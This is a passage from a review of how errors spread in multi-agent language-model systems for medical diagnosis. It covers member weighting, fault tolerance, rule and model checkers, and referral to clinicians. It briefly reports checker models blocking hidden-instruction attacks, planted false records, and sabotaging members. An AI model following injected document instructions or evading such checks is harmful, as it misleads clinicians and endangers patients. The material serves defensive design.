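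However, a well-calibrated model can still lack skill. A model that rates every yes-or-no finding at 50 per cent and is right half the time has a calibration error of zero, so this rule would give it the highest weight even though it contributes nothing. *HalluCXR* also reports that choosing the right model for every finding would give a score of 99.9 per cent. That score is less promising than it sounds, because at least one of the six models must be right whenever they disagree on a yes-or-no question, and the difficulty is knowing which one.

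Another option is to have the receiver, rather than the sender, judge how reliable a message is. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) weights members' messages by a measure of their confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that this relies on members reporting their confidence honestly, and has each receiver score the messages it gets. That paper is concerned with sabotage, but an honest member can be overconfident too. However, a receiver with the same blind spot as the sender will still give the sender's mistake a high score.

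Members can also judge each other's reasoning openly. In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026), such peer review consistently beat a majority vote on medical questions. The best single model, GPT-OSS 20B, averaged 77.7 per cent and the weakest 43.7. Majority votes scored between 72.2 and 78.9 per cent, depending on which models took part, so the worst group scored over five points below the best single model and the best group about one point above it.

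### Weighting by contribution

A member can be accurate and still add nothing, if the others already know everything it knows. Some researchers therefore estimate each member's contribution with the *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory. If $v(S)$ is the score of a group containing only the members in $S$, and $N$ is the full group, then member $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

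A member's Shapley value is the average improvement it brings when it joins the group, taken over every order in which the members could join. *CoMMa* (2026) builds estimates of this kind into a group that supports cancer treatment decisions.

The relevant figure for masking member $i$ is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, the full group's score minus its score without that member. The Shapley value is a fair way to share credit, but it can mislead a developer deciding whom to mask. Suppose members A, B and C score 80, 75 and 60 alone. A and B together score 84, A and C 79, B and C 74, and all three 82. Removing C would raise the score by two points, so C's figure is −2. C's Shapley value is still 19, compared with 34 for A and 29 for B, because it includes credit for the 60 points C scores alone, measured against zero for no members.

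The calculation also needs a score for every possible subgroup, so a team of six requires running 63 subgroups on the same cases. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries to avoid this by estimating contributions from the content of a single completed run. Its medical test used three members on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria. The members solved separate parts of the problem and did not affect each other, an arrangement chosen to satisfy the theory's assumptions. Errors spread in chains and debates, where members do affect each other.

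### Removing members or links for good

Sometimes a developer can leave the weaker members out from the start. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested this on 3,076 questions from four medical sets, using a larger and a smaller recent model from each of six developer families. All twelve voting together scored 88.0 per cent, slightly below the best single model's 88.3. When only the six larger models voted, they scored 89.0.

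| | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MedBullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 94.7 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 87.8 |
| All twelve | 93.9 | 83.4 | 82.2 | 88.1 |
| Six larger models | 95.1 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 89.1 |

Removing the smaller models raised scores on three sets and lowered them by 1.4 points on PubMedQA, for an overall gain of one point. This required no judgement during the run and no similarity scores, and it halved the number of model calls. Any masking method should have to beat this alternative.

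A less drastic step than masking is to cut individual links. Masking hides a member's output from everyone, while cutting a link hides it from only one reader. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* chooses the links to limit faulty members' influence on the group. It builds on an older family of algorithms in which each machine discards the most extreme values it receives before averaging the others. That works well for temperatures or positions, but diagnoses have no obvious middle, so the method needs some other score to decide which messages are extreme, which again raises the problem of measuring agreement.

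In *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) mask what members carry over from earlier rounds of a debate. This suits a member that was wrong once but is otherwise useful.

### Fault-tolerant groups

Engineers have long known how to build computer networks that stay in agreement even when some of the computers send false or contradictory messages. This ability is called *Byzantine fault tolerance*, and several recent papers apply it to language models. The approach is appealing for hospitals, but it only guarantees agreement, and models can agree on a wrong diagnosis.

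*Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent System for Healthcare* (2025) reports 100 per cent "consensus accuracy" with up to 33 per cent faulty members. The system checks messages cryptographically and passes them from member to member until all have them. Agreement takes 45.7 milliseconds on average, which suggests that members compare messages without reconsidering the patient. If a member misreads the white cell count, its message is still authentic, so it passes every check and the system can deliver the wrong reading to everyone. If four of six members share a blind spot, the faulty share is twice what the system tolerates, even though no component has broken.

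A second line of work removes the coordinator. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) argues that an attack on a group's leader can degrade the whole system. An honest but weak aggregator poses a similar risk. *MediHive* has no coordinator during the discussion. Wang and Yang present this as a source of fault tolerance, but they report no run in which a member fails, and all five members are the same model.

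Their accuracy results don't show that decentralisation is better either. *MediHive* beat a coordinated group that Wang and Yang built themselves by 6.5 points on MedQA, using the same model throughout. But it beat *MedAgents*, which also relies on a central report, by only 0.6 points, or about 8 questions. On PubMedQA it was 0.2 points ahead of an ordinary panel debate.

Fault injection would provide the missing test of fault tolerance. In separate runs, a developer could silence one of the five members, give one member a plausible wrong answer, and give three members that same wrong answer, then compare the final diagnoses with those of an undisturbed run. A fault-tolerant group should pass the first two tests. No method that relies on the members' agreement can be expected to pass the third, which simulates a blind spot shared by most members.

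## Placing checks and referring cases to a clinician

A check can catch the shared mistakes that masking misses, because it can compare an answer with something outside the group. If every member calls the man's white cell count normal, a few lines of ordinary code can find the 15.2 in his record, compare it with the laboratory's reference range and flag the word "normal".

The evidence a check needs is often available before a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs on general tasks. In 72 per cent of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no member acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response removed the error. A check therefore needs to trigger an action, such as stopping the chain, sending the work back or calling a clinician.

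### What a check can compare an answer with

*DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a system that screens patients for diabetes risk. Fixed programs compare the finished report's numbers with the patient record, its stated risk level with the calculated score, its described trends with the patient's history, and its citations with the guideline passages the system retrieved. A language model then judges whether the recommendations follow from those passages.

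A statement that something is absent is harder to check because it has no supporting passage. *VERGE* (2026), which extracts symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer from clinical notes, verifies a "no" by searching the full note for the symptom and checking whether the text states that the patient has it now. A similar search could catch a member that writes "appetite normal" when the man's history contradicts this.

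A comparison with the record can't reveal that nobody ordered a necessary test. Catching this omission requires a completeness rule, such as one that forbids the chain from ruling out pancreatitis until someone has requested lipase or amylase.

The documents can also be wrong. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, planted plausible false statements in simulated patient files, such as a transfer letter that gave the wrong side for a collapsed lung. Six models then wrote serious errors into those records, and 58 per cent of those errors cited the altered document. A rule that only requires a statement to have a source would not catch the errors that cited one.

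### Where to put the checks

Singh and Pawar tested their financial chain with a check at every handoff and with a single check after the last member. Without any check, 60.7 per cent of the inserted errors survived. The single final check lowered this only to 58.4 per cent, while the handoff checks lowered it to 16.2 per cent. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

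This comparison understates the value of the end check, which could detect errors but had no later model to correct them. In a clinic, its flags would go to a person. A separate test better shows what a late check misses. In a chain without checks, a program given the correct figures detected 91.9 per cent of the errors after the first stage and 67.1 per cent after the last. Checking only at the end therefore misses roughly a quarter of the detectable errors, which is a good reason to add an early check while keeping the final one.

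The third handoff check missed most of the errors, but only 24.6 per cent of them were still in the text by then, so the check was better than this result suggests.

In 87 of 266 cases, the check caught and removed the wrong figure, but the next member did not use the correction, which left a gap. A clinical check should therefore insert the value from the record. False alarms were rare (1 in 266), as expected from a program that has the correct figures. A program can match laboratory values in the same way, but not a description such as "the pain moved to the lower right."

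A developer who has measured the chain by fault injection can place the first check by calculation. An error's expected cost is its frequency $f_k$ times its harm $\Delta_k$, so a check that catches and repairs a share $s_k$ of such errors saves about

$$f_k\,\Delta_k\,s_k$$

In the earlier invented example, wrong labels lowered accuracy by 0.6 points and missing scans lowered it by 2.1. A check that repairs 90 per cent of the wrong labels recovers 0.54 points, while one that repairs half of the missing scans recovers 1.05, so the check for missing scans should come first even though it is less reliable.

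If the models can write to the patient's record, each write also needs a check. All the serious errors that Eminovic and colleagues counted arose when a model wrote an entry or reported the task as complete.

### Handoffs that carry their sources

A program can check a model's statements much more easily if the model must write them in a fixed form. In the radiology simulation, each statement had fields for its certainty, the time it referred to and its sources. Eleven rules then tested, for example, whether the source existed, was current and belonged to the right examination.

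In one case, a CT scan showed an unexpected blood clot in the lung, which nobody had yet reported to the treating doctors. The model recorded this correctly, but it also listed a finding from the previous day's chest X-ray as "communicated in person", so a reader could have thought that someone had already passed on the CT findings. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The model then removed the statement and asked for someone to tell the doctors about the clot.

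It is less certain that structured handoffs improve accuracy. Barrak reports that they changed the accuracy of chains by between −2.3 and +36.2 points. The largest gain was on programming questions, where the accuracy of a chain of three copies of Claude rose from 61.4 to 97.6 per cent. But Claude was wrong on only 15 of 381 programming questions (about 4 per cent) as the first member of the structured chains, compared with 46 per cent when working alone. The first member receives no handoff, so most of this gain must have another cause, perhaps the instructions or the answer format. On logic questions, the structure changed accuracy by less than four points.

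The structured chains cost two to three times as much as a single model and raised the median delay from about 2 seconds to as much as 20 to 25. Their clearest benefit is that a developer can see where an error entered. But Barrak's method of attributing errors needs the correct answer, so a hospital could use it only after someone has established the diagnosis.

### Language models as checkers

Fixed rules can't judge whether a diagnosis makes sense, so some systems use additional models as checkers. In *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two models each decide whether a clinical note contains an error. If they disagree, a third decides after reading their reasoning and stated confidence. The same procedure locates the faulty sentence, and another model rewrites it.

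On a set of English clinical notes called MEDEC, this raised the share of notes judged correctly from 53.9 to 69.5 per cent with GPT-4o-mini, and from 69.6 to 77.0 per cent with Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, the best model. Settling disagreements through the third member did better than voting, by 4.2 points with GPT-4o-mini and 2.0 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Arabic notes, however, GPT-4o-mini became slightly less accurate, falling from 57.7 to 56.3 per cent.

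The improvement in locating errors may partly come from the answer format. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, *MedGuards* found the right sentence in 61 per cent of cases when it could write the sentence out, but in 36 per cent when it had to give the sentence's number. Gemini alone scored 41.5 per cent.

*MedGuards* also checks only the note. It might detect that "15.2, normal" contradicts itself, but if an earlier member had copied the count as 9.2, the note would look consistent and the mistake could be found only by checking the record.

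More checking layers do not always help. In *YaleNLP @ PerAnsSumm 2025*, Jang, Li and Cohan (2025) used layers of language models to identify and summarise different perspectives in health forum answers. On a combined quality score from 0 to 1, a group of Llama and Qwen models scored 0.359 with one layer, 0.438 with a second layer that verified the outputs, and 0.405 with a third meant to remove unsupported statements. They attribute the drop to over-correction. GPT-4o alone scored 0.494, so choosing a better model would have helped more than either added layer.

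### Counting missed errors and false alarms

Suppose a group of models makes 1,000 diagnoses, of which 100 are wrong. A check flags 80 of the wrong diagnoses and 5 per cent (45) of the 900 right ones, so it refers 125 cases, or 12.5 per cent, to a clinician. Of the 875 diagnoses it lets through, 20 (2.3 per cent) are wrong.

In general, if a share $w$ of outputs is wrong and the check flags a share $s$ of the wrong and $f$ of the right ones, then

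$$\text{flagged} = ws + (1-w)f, \qquad \text{wrong among the rest} = \frac{w(1-s)}{w(1-s)+(1-w)(1-f)}$$

A check that only flags diagnoses cannot itself make a correct one wrong. The 45 false alarms take up a clinician's time, but if the checker could replace diagnoses, it could turn all 45 correct diagnoses into errors.

The result gets worse if the checker has the same blind spots as the members. In the table below, the check catches 80 per cent of ordinary mistakes and none of those caused by these blind spots.

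| Shared mistakes, as a share of all wrong diagnoses | Patients flagged | Flags that are justified | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 64% | 2.3% |
| A quarter | 10.5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| Half | 8.5% | 47% | 6.6% |

The number of flags falls as the danger rises, so a hospital that tracks only its referral rate could mistake the last row for an improvement.

A checker from another company may still repeat the first model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer or with the same base architecture. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models that graded texts repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically for grading.

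The radiology simulation from October 2026 is the best recent test of such checks, although one model, rather than a group, did each task. Six current models each handled 91 versions of 48 invented cases. The figures are averages across the six models.

| Checks before each entry | Tasks with a serious error | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% | – |
| Fixed rules added | 16.7% | 36% |
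| Rules and a model checker | 13.2% | 32% |

The two layers together removed about a third of the serious errors. The effect of the rules alone could be due to chance. The checker, Gemma-4-31B, did much better in earlier trials, where it stopped 24 of 25 scripted attacks and passed 16 or 17 of 20 correct sequences. Those attacks followed instructions hidden in documents, which are probably easier to recognise than a plausible wrong statement. A developer should therefore measure the catch rate on mistakes the members actually make.

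For the two models that ran locally, Eminovic and colleagues also tried the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker. It did not reduce errors further, and its blocks were unjustified about as often. They suggest that the remaining errors come from misleading documents that look well supported. If so, giving the checker better evidence would help more than making it more capable.

The full set of checks blocked 595 actions in 546 tasks, 404 of them unnecessarily. The models could revise a blocked action, and the share of tasks completed correctly did not fall detectably. Sending every blocked action to a clinician instead would have caused more than one interruption per task on average. But when blocked actions went back to the models, 24 per cent of the tasks with a justified block still ended with a serious error.

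### Disagreement as a reason to refer

A group of models can also use disagreement among its answers to decide which cases to refer, without a separate checker. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 general questions that required several searches. When a model followed at most two different sequences of steps across its ten runs, it was right on 82 to 87 per cent of the questions, compared with 41 to 65 per cent when it followed four or more. Part of this gap arises because difficult questions cause both inconsistency and errors.

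When answers were given only if three runs agreed, accuracy for three of the four models rose from between 74 and 82 per cent for a single run to 87 to 88 per cent, but they answered only 54 to 62 per cent of the questions. The fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, gained about one percentage point. Agreement between runs also identified errors better than the models' own confidence ratings, which were close to chance. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that even highly accurate medical models often fail to abstain when uncertain. The decision to refer a case should therefore not depend on a model reporting that it is uncertain.

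In a panel, the votes to check are those cast before the discussion. Nguyen and colleagues found that unanimous final answers on MedQA were right in 81 to 94 per cent of cases if the first votes had also been unanimous, but in only 58 to 63 per cent if the first votes had been split two to one. A rule based only on the final votes treats both groups alike.

In their results for Qwen3 32B, the panel was wrong on 16.7 per cent of the questions. If the fifth of questions with the least agreement in the first votes were referred to a clinician, the panel would be wrong on 10.2 per cent of the rest. Using agreement in the final votes instead would leave 15.5 per cent wrong. Per 100 questions, the clinician would see about 8.5 of the 16.7 errors using the first votes, about 4.3 using the final votes, and 3.3 if the 20 questions were picked at random.

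Unanimous first votes can also be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) collected eight answers to each MedQA question, mainly from the small model Qwen3-8B. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4 per cent). On expert-level questions, where the system did little better than guessing, 79 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong.

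Checking for inconsistent behaviour may miss a larger share of a better model's errors. In Mehta's test of four models, the most accurate, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 61 per cent of its errors on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B.

Wang, Wang and Yang challenge a unanimous answer by retrieving evidence against it and asking again. This changed 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of right ones. At those rates, among 1,000 unanimous answers with 134 wrong, the challenge would change 19 to 36 wrong answers but also 29 to 48 right ones. The challenge is therefore better for ranking cases for referral than for replacing answers. When it was combined with a measure of whether the eight explanations support one another, the system could answer 55 per cent of the unanimous questions with 9.0 per cent of those answers wrong,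 a modest improvement given that nearly half of the cases were referred.

*From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses a statistical rule that lists every plausible answer and refers the question if there is more than one. On general exam questions, it flagged 81.9 per cent of the wrong answers that the models all agreed on, but only 11.4 per cent in mathematics, where the models assigned high confidence even to wrong answers.

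Some cases should go to a clinician even if every member agrees, because an error would be dangerous. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) arranges members in three tiers, like nurses, physicians and specialists. Each member reports the risk, its confidence and whether to escalate. A single request is enough to propose moving the case up a tier, but the next tier may refuse. Requests for human review often came from members that reported confidence above 0.90 and rated the risk as high or critical.

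Removing the first tier harmed safety most. This makes sense, because a dangerous case that the first tier keeps never reaches the other tiers. In a small study, clinicians' feedback raised the system's triage accuracy from 40 to 60 per cent. The system had scored 62 per cent on the main triage test without clinicians, so the cases in the small study were probably harder than average.

### What the clinician should see

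Referring a case to a clinician is of little use if the clinician sees only a polished final answer. Wang and colleagues' *Unanimously Wrong* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who saw erroneous suggestions from a language model lost 14 points of diagnostic accuracy, even though they had received training in AI. A clinician may therefore follow a wrong consensus, as a model in the group does.

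For the man with abdominal pain, a useful screen would show that two members first chose a stomach infection and one chose appendicitis. It would include the dissenting member's reasons (the pain had moved and the white cell count was 15.2), with links to the history and the blood test. If the system masked that answer, the screen should show this and the reason, because the clinician can't otherwise know that anyone suggested appendicitis. It should also list any failed check and any recommended test that nobody ordered.

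*CHORAL* (2026) assesses patients from health data they collect themselves. Each specialist member reviews the joint assessment claim by claim and gives evidence for and against each one. Members are instructed to preserve differences that the evidence supports. Clinicians see "agree" or "disagree", but "disagree" also covers claims that only need a qualification, so the reasons should appear beside the label. *DIASENTINEL* shows its flags next to the report without changing the text, so the clinician can judge whether the flag or the report is right.

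### Responsibility and regulation

If the model interpreting a blood count mislabels it and the patient is sent home with appendicitis, it is unclear who should be held responsible. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 articles, describes this as a problem of "many hands". The developer, the hospital and the clinician each control part of the process but not the outcome, which can leave the patient without clear redress.

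Xie and colleagues discuss a proposal to make vendors responsible for technical accuracy within stated limits, while clinicians keep the final say on clinical judgement. This may place too much responsibility on clinicians. The paper also reports that apparent consensus among a system's members is hard to challenge, and that people tend to credit the system for successes and blame themselves for failures. Giving clinicians the final say is fair only if they can see where the members disagree and have time to examine the disagreement.

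To make errors traceable, they recommend a tamper-evident log that records each member's role, input, output and confidence, which member used the output next, and whether a human overrode it. In the appendicitis case, the log would show which member wrote "normal" and whether the diagnosing member received the original number.

According to Xie and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have logging, meaningful human oversight, risk management throughout their use, and monitoring after they reach the market. They also cite World Health Organization guidance that calls for continued oversight and auditable decisions. The Act's classification of a product determines which duties apply and from what date, so developers need to check the current official text. Xie and colleagues add that existing approval rules largely assume a fixed product whose failures someone can trace,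 which may not be true of a group of interacting models.
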